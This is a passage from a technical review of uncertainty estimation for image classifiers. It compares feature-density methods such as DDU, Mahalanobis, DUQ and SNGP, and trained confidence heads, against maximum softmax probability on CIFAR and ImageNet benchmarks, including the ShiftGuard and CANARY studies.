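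On CIFAR-10, the trained head's advantage stayed close to its starting value for every approach. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. It grew further on Stanford Cars, where the ensemble was the only approach to which the head added little.

The CIFAR-100 result is the most encouraging for trained heads because the advantage survived temperature scaling, so a wrong average confidence can't fully explain it. By contrast, Corbière and colleagues found that a ConfidNet head on frozen features had the same AUPR as MSP on that dataset. Their head was trained on the classifier's training images, on which the classifier made few errors, while this one was trained on held-out images.

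The experiment doesn't show how much the ranking would improve. Rabanser and Papernot plot the change in advantage since the first epoch, so a head with a large but constant advantage would appear at zero. A single temperature also leaves some miscalibration, and a head can gain an advantage by correcting it without changing the order of any inputs. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the advantage "precisely quantifies the remaining ranking error", but neither their bound nor this measurement supports a claim that exact. Measuring the improvement would require using the head's output to accept or refuse predictions, and comparing its AUROC with that of temperature-scaled MSP on the same classifier.

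## Deep deterministic uncertainty and other feature-density methods

A trained head learns from labelled examples, so its output has little basis when an input resembles none of them. Feature-density methods handle such inputs by fitting a simple statistical model to the features of the training inputs. They treat a new input as uncertain if the model gives it a low density. They require no examples of the classifier's errors.

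### Why confidence can be high far from the data

Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature x, normally distributed with mean −2 in one class and mean 2 in the other, and with variance 1 in both. The gap between the two logits is then 4x, and the density of x is the average of the two normal densities.

| x | Confidence | Density | −log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 2.9 |
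| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | nearly 1 | 0.0088 | 4.7 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 33.6 |

The point 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer class centre, so it is unlikely to have come from either class. Yet the classifier's confidence is higher there than at 2, the centre of a class. The calculation is correct because an input at 10 that did come from one of the two classes would almost certainly be from the second. Softmax probabilities are conditional on the input coming from one of the classes and do not measure whether it did.

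*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in deep networks. The final layer computes each logit from the dot product of the features and a weight vector, so confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, not on distance from the training data.

Confidence on foreign inputs isn't always high, however. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can differ between networks trained on the same data. Suppose two networks output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) for a foreign input. The average of their outputs has an entropy of 0.69, the same as for an ambiguous input on which both networks output (0.5, 0.5). But each network's own output has an entropy of only 0.06 on the foreign input, which makes that input look much more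 certain than the ambiguous one. Comparing the outputs of an ensemble reveals the disagreement, which a single softmax output can't show.

### Deep deterministic uncertainty, step by step

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) as a cheap alternative to an ensemble. It has five steps:

1. Train a softmax classifier that has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Apply spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances.
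2. Run the training images through the finished network once and store the feature vector z of each.
3. For each class c, compute its share π_c of the images, the mean μ_c of its features and their covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the features vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the normal density and the sum runs over the classes. Use −log q(z) as the epistemic uncertainty.
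5. Use the entropy of the softmax output, after temperature scaling if necessary, as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Mukhoti and colleagues check the density first. If it is low, they treat the input as foreign and trust neither the prediction nor its entropy. Otherwise, they use the entropy to separate ambiguous inputs from clear ones. In the one-dimensional example, 10 is foreign, 0 is ambiguous and 2 is clear.

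DDU keeps the softmax layer for class probabilities, although the Gaussians could also supply them. The Gaussian parameters that describe the features best are generally not those that give the best class probabilities. When Mukhoti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to artificial data in which 4% of the labels were wrong, the model predicted a class with certainty at a point that the label noise had made ambiguous.

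### Why adding the two scores fails

Adding the two scores to get a single number gives a poor predictor of error. In the one-dimensional example, the sum is 2.9 + 0.7 = 3.6 at x = 0 and 4.7 + 0 = 4.7 at x = 4.5. The point x = 4.5 therefore counts as more uncertain, although the classifier is wrong about once in 66 million times there and half the time at x = 0.

The problem gets worse with more features. If the features of a class exactly followed a 512-dimensional Gaussian, the −log density of ordinary images of that class would have a standard deviation of 16. The entropy over ten classes can't exceed 2.3, so the density would almost entirely determine how the sum ranks images.

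Feature density is a poor measure of ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of artificial ones that could be either of two digits. The densities of the clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. Giving density a smaller weight in the sum would help detect errors on familiar inputs but weaken the detection of foreign ones.

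Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, instead multiply every logit by a number s between 0 and 1. They get s by rescaling the log density using the lowest and highest values among the training images. This gives the same class probabilities as a temperature of 1/s for that input. An input with equal logits stays ambiguous at any s, while the point 4.5, with a logit gap of 18, keeps a confidence of 0.9999 even if s is 0.5. The product therefore avoids the mistake that the sum makes. However, any input with a lower density than every training image gets s = 0 and equal probabilities for all classes, even if the classifier's prediction was right.

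### What the original paper found

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly tested DDU on OOD detection. The table gives AUROC values, averaged over 25 runs, for a 28-layer network, Wide-ResNet-28-10. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The ensemble's score is the entropy of its average prediction.

| Training data | Foreign images | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
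| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

DDU did about as well as the ensemble while using one network instead of five. Its largest gain in AUROC over softmax entropy was 0.10, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN. Using the density without spectral normalisation was enough to produce the whole gain, with an AUROC of 0.875. Spectral normalisation alone produced most of it, raising the AUROC of softmax entropy to 0.854. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation changed the AUROC of softmax entropy by less than 0.01, so most of the gain there depended on using the density.

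For ImageNet, the out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Softmax entropy from a ResNet-50 did about as well as chance on them, with an AUROC of 0.507. DDU reached 0.594 with that network and 0.632 with a wider one, while ensembles of three networks reached 0.555 and 0.580 respectively. DDU clearly did better, but even 0.632 is low for practical use.

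Mukhoti and colleagues also used the density to choose which images to label. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. A network needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy when they chose images by density and 245 when they chose by softmax entropy. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when they chose by disagreement among its members. The difference between density and entropy was larger when ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1. Choosing by density then led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by entropy, which favours ambiguous digits, never led to more than about 50%.

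None of these tests measured whether low density predicts errors on familiar images. DDU did less well on the benchmarks that measured this and on those that used corrupted photographs.

### Three related methods

DDU combines parts of three earlier methods. They differ in the score they compute and in how much they change the classifier.

| Method | Uncertainty score | Changes to the classifier |
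|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over the classes | None |
| DUQ | Distance to the nearest class centre | New output layer and loss, gradient penalty |
| SNGP | Entropy of the output of a Gaussian process | New output layer, spectral normalisation |
| DDU | −log Σ π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) | Spectral normalisation |

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis method. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation from a class mean by the standard deviation in that direction. A deviation of 2 where the variance is 4 adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 where the variance is 0.01 adds 25.

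Unlike DDU, the method uses one covariance matrix for all classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces this choice to linear discriminant analysis. If the classes are Gaussians with the same covariance, the log of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the features, as a softmax layer assumes. In the one-dimensional example, the gap is 4x, which is linear in x. If each class has its own covariance, the log ratio also contains squared terms.

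The full method has three further steps, none of which DDU uses. It computes the distance in several layers of the network. For each layer, it then shifts the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class and measures the distance again. Finally, a logistic regression trained on familiar and foreign examples combines the layers' scores into one. The developer therefore needs foreign examples in advance, and the detector may work less well on other kinds of foreign examples.

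Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), replaces the softmax layer with one centre e_c per class. Each class has its own matrix W_c, which maps the features f(x) to n numbers, and the class score is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c. During training, each centre is a moving average of its class's features, and the network minimises a separate binary loss for each class. A penalty pushes the norm of the gradient of Σ K_c with respect to the input towards 1, so that the output changes when the input changes, but not too fast.

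Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from out-of-distribution ones. With σ = 0.1, the value Hofman and colleagues use, an input that differs from a class centre by 0.3 per dimension has a K_c of 0.011. An ambiguous digit halfway between two centres that are 0.6 apart per dimension therefore gets almost as low a score as an image far from every centre.

DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues couldn't get it to converge on CIFAR-100, and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, probably because of the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and choosing the settings carefully made training possible, but DDU remained more stable. Mucsányi and colleagues left DUQ out of their ImageNet tests because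 of memory and stability problems. DUQ needs so much memory because it has a separate weight matrix W_c for each class. If each matrix maps 2,048 features to 512 numbers, 1,000 classes need about a billion weights.

SNGP starts from a property that Liu and colleagues call distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. They derive the need for it from a worst-case argument. If an input has probability r of coming from the familiar domain, the safest output is

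r · (the classifier's probabilities) + (1 − r) · (equal probabilities for all classes).

For a two-class network with a confidence of 0.99 and r = 0.2, this gives 0.60. The formula requires an estimate of r, which distance from the training data can provide.

SNGP obtains this distance from its Gaussian process, a model whose variance depends on how similar an input is to the training examples. Similarity is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two feature vectors. With a single noise-free training example, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An exact calculation over a large dataset would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with a layer of fixed random cosine features and a Bayesian linear layer.

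When Mukhoti and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10, DUQ had AUROCs of 0.937 on SVHN, 0.859 on CIFAR-100 and 0.868 on Tiny ImageNet. SNGP had 0.940, 0.911 and 0.900. DDU scored higher than both on all three datasets, though it beat SNGP by only 0.002 on CIFAR-100. A special output layer therefore doesn't seem necessary for this task.

### Feature collapse and the two-sided bound

All four methods measure distance or density among features, so they can fail if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. For example, a network that separates birds from aeroplanes may only need to detect feathers, so a feather duster could get the same features as a bird, and no density estimate could tell them apart.

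Training for classification encourages this loss of information, because details that don't help to separate the known classes don't reduce the loss. DUQ, SNGP and DDU try to prevent it by keeping distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ U · d(x₁, x₂),

where L and U are positive constants. A mapping with this property is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

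Spectral normalisation is meant to supply both bounds. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the method rescales the weights whenever this factor exceeds a chosen coefficient. In an ordinary layer, this gives only an upper bound, but in a residual block, which outputs x + g(x), it can give both. If g stretches distances by at most α, two inputs at distance d have outputs whose distance is between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. As long as α is below 1, the block can't map two different inputs to the same output.

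These factors multiply across blocks. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 12 residual blocks, so with α = 0.5 the bound allows the whole stack to stretch a distance by a factor of 130 or shrink it to 0.0002 of its original size, which is not complete collapse but is very close to it.

### Does the bound hold in practice?

Mukhoti and colleagues chose a coefficient of 3 by cross-validation in their Dirty-MNIST experiments. If g consists of two convolutions, each with a spectral norm of 3, it can stretch distances by a factor of up to 9, and the lower bound becomes −8d. This bound guarantees nothing, because distances are never negative. Collapse is already possible at α = 1, because a block with g(x) = −x outputs zero for every input.

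No coefficient can make the lower bound hold for all images in a network like this one. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers and the final features of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 consist of 640, and no continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one can map every input to a different output. Liu and colleagues point out that a large reduction in dimension can preserve distances. This is possible for a restricted set of inputs, such as natural photographs if they occupy a small part of the space of all pixel values, but an out-of-distribution input may not belong to that set.

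*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) gives some support for a weaker claim. It proves, under certain assumptions, that residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images, meaning their coarse shapes and shading without fine detail. The proof requires coefficients of at most 1, but the result appeared to hold with larger ones in the experiments. Hofman and colleagues describe DDU's features as approximately bi-Lipschitz, which is a reasonable description of how trained networks behave, though the usual settings don't guarantee it. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead builds the bounds into the network's parameters, in a version of DUQ without the gradient penalty.

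Mukhoti and colleagues also ran DDU's density estimate with and without spectral normalisation, which shows how much the method depends on it. These are the AUROC values.

| Network and training data | Foreign images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
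| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 |

Spectral normalisation made a large difference in only one of the six comparisons. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, did worse than the Wide-ResNet with or without spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. The comparison can't establish this, because the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy.

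In a larger test, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, also found that spectral normalisation did not significantly improve the detection of classes absent from training. They trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes and tested them on 266 others that look different but come from the same collection, so a detector could not succeed just because two datasets used different cameras or image formats.

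### Does input distance track meaning?

Even a bound that held exactly would be useful only if distance between inputs reflected what the images show. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together tend to produce this correspondence, because the upper bound keeps meaningless pixel changes from having large effects and the lower bound keeps meaningful changes from disappearing.

However, both bounds apply equally to meaningful and meaningless changes. Spectral normalisation limits feature distances relative to pixel distances, which can be misleading. Suppose a handwritten 3 has 630 black background pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. Lightening the whole background by 0.2 moves the image by 0.2 × √630, or 5.0. Adding a white stroke of 20 pixels, which might be enough to turn the 3 into an 8, moves it by √20, or 4.5. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would treat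 the background change as larger. A good classifier has to treat the stroke as the larger change, so accuracy and strict distance preservation conflict.

Liu and colleagues' formal definition has a separate problem, which is that it measures distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all training inputs. For the two Gaussian classes, this average is x² + 5, or 5 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 2. The sparse region between the classes would therefore count as closer to the data than the centre of either class, although its density is only about a quarter as high. The Gaussian process in SNGP doesn't have this problem because it relies on similarity to individual examples.

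### Too few images for each covariance matrix

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,280 images can describe variation in at most 1,279 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 769 others. The matrix then has no inverse, so the Gaussian density in step 4 of DDU doesn't exist.

The problem also affects smaller datasets. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, so each class's features have no variance in at least 141 directions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which is enough to avoid the problem. Mukhoti and colleagues' published algorithm includes no correction, but they report results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, so their implementation presumably includes one.

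The usual correction adds a small number ε to the variance in every direction. This makes the matrix invertible, but the score can then depend heavily on ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a deviation of 0.01 in one of the empty directions adds 10 to the squared distance. If a new image deviated by that much in all 769 empty directions, they would add 7,690, or 769 if ε were ten times larger. The average squared distance under a correctly fitted Gaussian would be 2,048.

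Choosing a threshold from the training images makes this worse. These images have no deviation in the empty directions of their own class, because their features determined which directions were empty. Nearly every new image has some, so it looks less common than the training images, even if it shows the same kind of object. A threshold that accepts 99% of the training images could reject most familiar new ones. The AUROC doesn't reveal this fault because it compares familiar test images with foreign ones without using a threshold.

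Belghazi and Lopez-Paz had even less data for each covariance matrix. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a held-out tenth of the training images, or about 128 images per class, for networks with 512 or 2,048 features. Their result on spectral normalisation is therefore weak evidence about DDU's density score, but it is still informative about the scores computed from softmax outputs.

A shared covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis method, avoids the shortage because it is estimated from all 1.28 million images, but it assumes that every class varies in the same way. If photographs of one dog breed vary far more than photographs of traffic lights, the shared matrix will make unusual photographs of that breed seem too unfamiliar and unusual photographs of traffic lights seem too familiar. A compromise is to average each class's matrix with the shared one. This keeps some of the differences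 between classes, and the averaged matrix is always invertible if the shared one is.

### Tighter classes and multi-scale distances

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) examined a different kind of collapse, called neural collapse, in which the features of each known class tend to contract around the class mean late in training. A training term called CenterLoss strengthens this effect by penalising the distance between features and their class mean. Ray found that tighter classes made foreign inputs harder to detect, contrary to the paper's initial hypothesis.

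The detector takes features from two layers of a ResNet-18, an earlier one meant to capture texture and a later one meant to capture the content of the image. The detector scales the features to unit length and computes the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix, adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance in each direction. A small network then combines this distance with the softmax entropy and a measure of similarity to the nearest class mean. This network is trained on familiar images, along with 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of random noise.

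Ray trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested the detector on SVHN, 50 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise. In a single run of each version, the average AUROC was 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it. Five runs of the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, and the best of them reached 0.9448. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is about the size of the reported effect. The result therefore only suggests that CenterLoss lowers AUROC, and more runs are needed to confirm it.

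One of Ray's explanations is that tighter classes leave less room between them for foreign inputs. This can't be the whole reason, because the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for spread. If all features, familiar and foreign, moved closer together by the same factor, every distance would stay the same, apart from a change due to the added 10⁻⁵. CenterLoss would do harm if it pulled foreign inputs towards the class means more strongly than it tightened the classes. This would be feature collapse in the sense used earlier, but Ray didn't measure it directly.

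The evidence for the multi-scale distance is also limited. The plain Mahalanobis method averaged 0.679 in the same study, well below the 0.867 of ordinary MSP. But it used a network with 87% accuracy, while the new detector used one with 93%, and only the new detector was trained on foreign examples. Removing the earlier layer reduced the average from 0.9366 to 0.9270, again in single runs. The study tested no version without the trained combination, so the results don't show how well the multi-scale distance works alone.

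Ray also states that training on SVHN images was important because the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.9163 to 0.8914 without them. But in the results table, 0.8914 is the value for CIFAR-100, and the value for SVHN rose to 0.9222. According to the table, a detector trained with only random noise as out-of-distribution input detected SVHN images at least as well as one trained on them.

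## How well the methods detect misclassified inputs

Most of the results so far come from papers that each tested one method on their own networks, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. Mucsányi and colleagues reduced this problem by reimplementing nineteen methods, including methods from all four families, and starting each from a pretrained ResNet-50.

### Eighteen methods on one kind of network

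The researchers trained the network for another 50 epochs on ImageNet with each method, chose the settings using validation data, and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. The baseline, an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, reached an accuracy of 0.785. DUQ had problems on ImageNet and was excluded, which left eighteen methods. The table gives the ranks of nine of them on unshifted images, with 1 as the best. Selective accuracy is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve.

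| Method | AUROC for errors | Selective accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Posterior network | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Baseline | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Temperature scaling | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| DDU | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| Correctness prediction | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Loss prediction | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| Mahalanobis | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's, so a difference of a few ranks in the first column means little. Temperature scaling detected errors about as well as the baseline and was much better calibrated.

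Neither the loss prediction head nor the correctness prediction head ranked errors better than the baseline, and the two had the worst calibration of all the methods. Both heads learned alongside the classifier from its training images. A correctness head trained this way tends to overestimate how often the classifier is right on new images, which fits its poor ECE. The ECE of loss prediction is hard to interpret because a predicted loss isn't a probability.

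Mucsányi and colleagues used DDU's feature density only for OOD detection. To detect misclassified inputs, they used the best of the scores computed from its softmax output. DDU's thirteenth place therefore reflects a temperature-scaled classifier with spectral normalisation, and is not evidence about feature density.

The Mahalanobis method failed to rank errors using features. Its final step is a logistic regression trained to separate clean images from corrupted ones, so it isn't trained to separate right from wrong predictions among clean images. Its scores were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while nearly all the other methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. Across methods and ways of computing their scores, those with a higher correlation with disagreement tended to have a higher AUROC for detecting errors (correlation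 0.76). This suggests that many mistakes on clean ImageNet involve ambiguous images, which feature density isn't meant to detect. However, the Mahalanobis method is an extreme outlier and could account for part of the 0.76 correlation.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests a method closer to plain feature density. It fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class, as DDU does, but uses only part of the feature space and scores each input under its predicted class. Its AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.70 and 0.75 on six networks. MSP averaged about 0.83 or more on each network, with or without distribution shift.

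### Why evidential methods lead on only one measure

Evidential deep learning and the posterior network output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. With two classes, the parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give average class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the larger parameters indicate less uncertainty about those probabilities, and a score can use this extra information.

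Mucsányi and colleagues found that both methods ranked errors considerably better than the baseline but produced less accurate classifiers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy from all methods.

A classifier with a lower AUROC can still have a better AUGRC if it is more accurate. Suppose one classifier has an accuracy of 0.785 and an AUROC of 0.86, while another has an accuracy of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.88. By the formula given earlier, AUGRC is 0.047 for the first and 0.054 for the second, so the first lets through fewer mistakes on average over all thresholds. The second would need an AUROC of about 0.92 to match the first.

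Across the benchmark, selective accuracy correlated strongly with plain accuracy (0.82) but much less with the AUROC for detecting errors (0.36). A developer who chooses a method by selective accuracy is therefore mostly choosing the most accurate classifier. That is reasonable for a new system, but it doesn't help someone who has to add a confidence score to an existing classifier.

### Agreement with earlier benchmarks

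ConfidNet also had no consistent advantage over MSP in the 2022 benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, which used other networks and datasets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* cites this benchmark as evidence that no score computed from the logits consistently beats MSP. Bernhardt and colleagues found similar results on medical images.

In all of these benchmarks, MSP is hard to beat with a single network. The deep ensemble did better than the baseline on all three measures in the table, but it required several times as much computation. The older benchmark is poor evidence about small differences in ranking because its main metric, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is flawed.

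### ShiftGuard: adding a distance made the ranking worse

A feature distance that ranks errors poorly by itself could still improve MSP if it contains information that MSP lacks. Two papers from 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 92.92%. Gogulapati measured how far each input was from the centre of its predicted class, after rescaling the 512 features to have the same spread. The centres came from 931 correctly classified images that the network had not trained on. Gogulapati then fitted a logistic regression that combined this distance with maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy, using another 1,000 images, 76 of them misclassified.

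| Score | AUROC | Mistakes in the 5,000 most trusted | Mistakes in the 9,000 most trusted | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 | 62.0% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 | 80.6% |

Adding the distance to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, so the choice of test images doesn't explain it. But Gogulapati trained only one network, so the interval doesn't measure how much the drop would vary between networks.

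Certified coverage is the share of test images accepted under a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati used 1,000 further labelled images to find thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted images below 5%, correcting for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size considered. The guarantee is conservative, since the error rate on the test set was only 2.05% with the entropy threshold.

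With 250 labelled images instead of 1,000, MSP and entropy still certified about 71% coverage, while the distance and the three-part score certified none. With so few images, the correction requires a threshold to accept at least 171 images with no mistakes, or at least 220 with one. At the error rates seen on the test set, entropy would accept 175 images without a mistake in about one sample out of three, and the three-part score in about one out of sixteen. Using the distance clearly worsens the results, but the difference between 71% and no coverage is also partly due to luck.

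### CANARY: a small gain from another part of the features

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* begins with the fact that MSP reduces hundreds of features to one number. In a vision transformer with 768 features, a very small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves MSP almost unchanged. The same is true of any single-number score, including the one the paper proposes, so this doesn't show that MSP discards useful information about errors.

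The paper's experiments are more informative. For a distance used alone, comparing each input with its predicted class instead of with all the training data raised the AUROC by 0.056. When the distance was part of a combined score with MSP, the same change added only about 0.002. Most of what the class-specific distance measures is therefore already in MSP. The proposed method, CANARY, tries to isolate the rest in four steps:

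1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them from all features.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance into a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert MSP into a similar percentile s_m, the share that have a lower MSP.
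4. Compute w · log s_m + (1 − w) · log s_r as the confidence score, with the weight w that gives the highest AUROC on clean validation images.

The weight w determines how much the distance can change the confidence. For example, an input may start at the 0.50 percentile for both MSP and distance. If its distance then rises until only 5% of the correctly classified images are further away, with w = 0.95 its confidence falls as much as if its MSP percentile had dropped from 0.50 to 0.44. With w = 0.70, the equivalent drop is from 0.50 to 0.19.

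The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors made by five ImageNet networks. The last two columns are averages over 77 sets of shifted images, consisting of corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs and artistic renditions.

| Network | MSP, clean | w | MSP, shifted | CANARY, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
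| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY did better than MSP on every network, by 0.0008 to 0.0088. Its AUROC was at least as high as that of MSP in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and test set, and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. This consistency is more impressive for the three networks where the distance has a real influence on the score. For the others, w is 0.95, so the score is almost entirely MSP and can hardly do much worse than it.

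The gains were larger for networks whose MSP ranked errors less well on clean images. The paper calls this the headroom law and supports it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in how they were fine-tuned. The version with a clean AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. This is only one pair, and fine-tuning also changes the features CANARY uses to compute its distance, so the quality of MSP may not fully explain the difference.

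CANARY also beat nearly all of the other eighteen scores in the comparison, but these did not include MSP with a temperature chosen to rank errors or the normalised logit score of Cattelan and Silva. Both are meant to improve on MSP where it performs poorly, which is also where CANARY helps most. They use only the logits, so they might provide some of the gain on EfficientNet-B4 without the stored training features that CANARY needs (about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16).

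### Why one combination hurt and the other helped

The two papers used different distance measures, networks, test images and rules for combining the scores. The last of these differences is probably the main reason ShiftGuard performed worse.

Gogulapati's logistic regression adds the three scores after dividing each by its standard deviation. MSP had a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074. Two images with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.9999 are therefore only 0.13 standard deviations apart, although the second has an implied chance of error a hundred times lower. Entropy has the same problem, because it is also close to its limit for all confident images. The distance varies much more among these images, so adding it can easily reverse their order. CANARY avoids this by using percentiles, which spread the confident images evenly.

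Gogulapati suggests this explanation without testing it, but the published numbers are consistent with it. Adding the distance raised the number of mistakes in the 5,000 most trusted predictions from 8 to 34 but barely changed the number in the 9,000 most trusted, so the damage was among the confident images. Having only 76 misclassified images for the fit is a less likely cause, because a badly fitted regression should also produce worse probabilities. The average squared error of the estimated error probabilities was almost the same with the distance (0.0535) as without it (0.0533). The regression was fitted to produce good probabilities, which does not guarantee a good ranking.

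*A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests this more directly with another feature score, the reconstruction error from kernel principal component analysis. Multiplying MSP by a factor based on this error lowered the AUROC by 0.056 to 0.106 on four networks. When CANARY's rule was used to combine the same kind of error with MSP, the AUROC ranged from 0.027 below that of MSP alone to 0.0035 above it. Changing only the rule removed most of the loss, so a poor rule can easily lower the AUROC by 0.042, the amount ShiftGuard lost.

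A good rule does not guarantee an improvement over maximum softmax probability (MSP). Under CANARY's rule, the reconstruction error did worse than MSP in six of eight cases, while CANARY's own distance improved MSP on all four networks. Gogulapati's distance uses every feature and a single centre per class, so it probably repeats much of what MSP already measures.

The type of network may also matter. CANARY's distance alone had an AUROC of about 0.75 on vision transformers, but only 0.55 to 0.57 on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. Those two are closer to Gogulapati's ResNet-18, so even a careful combination might have added almost nothing to ShiftGuard. CANARY's gains were also measured on shifted images, while ShiftGuard's loss was measured on clean ones. The choice of w = 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 suggests that the distance adds little on clean images for those networks too.

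### Why the baseline is hard to beat

Most of the methods detect errors on ImageNet about equally well, but they fall short of the maximum. Mucsányi and colleagues call the task saturated because every method except Mahalanobis had a selective accuracy above 0.91 and few beat the baseline. For a classifier with an accuracy of 0.785, however, a random ranking gives a selective accuracy of 0.785 and a perfect one gives 0.975, so 0.91 is only about two thirds of the way from random to perfect. Some of the remaining gap can't be closed, because ambiguous images make a perfect ranking impossible.

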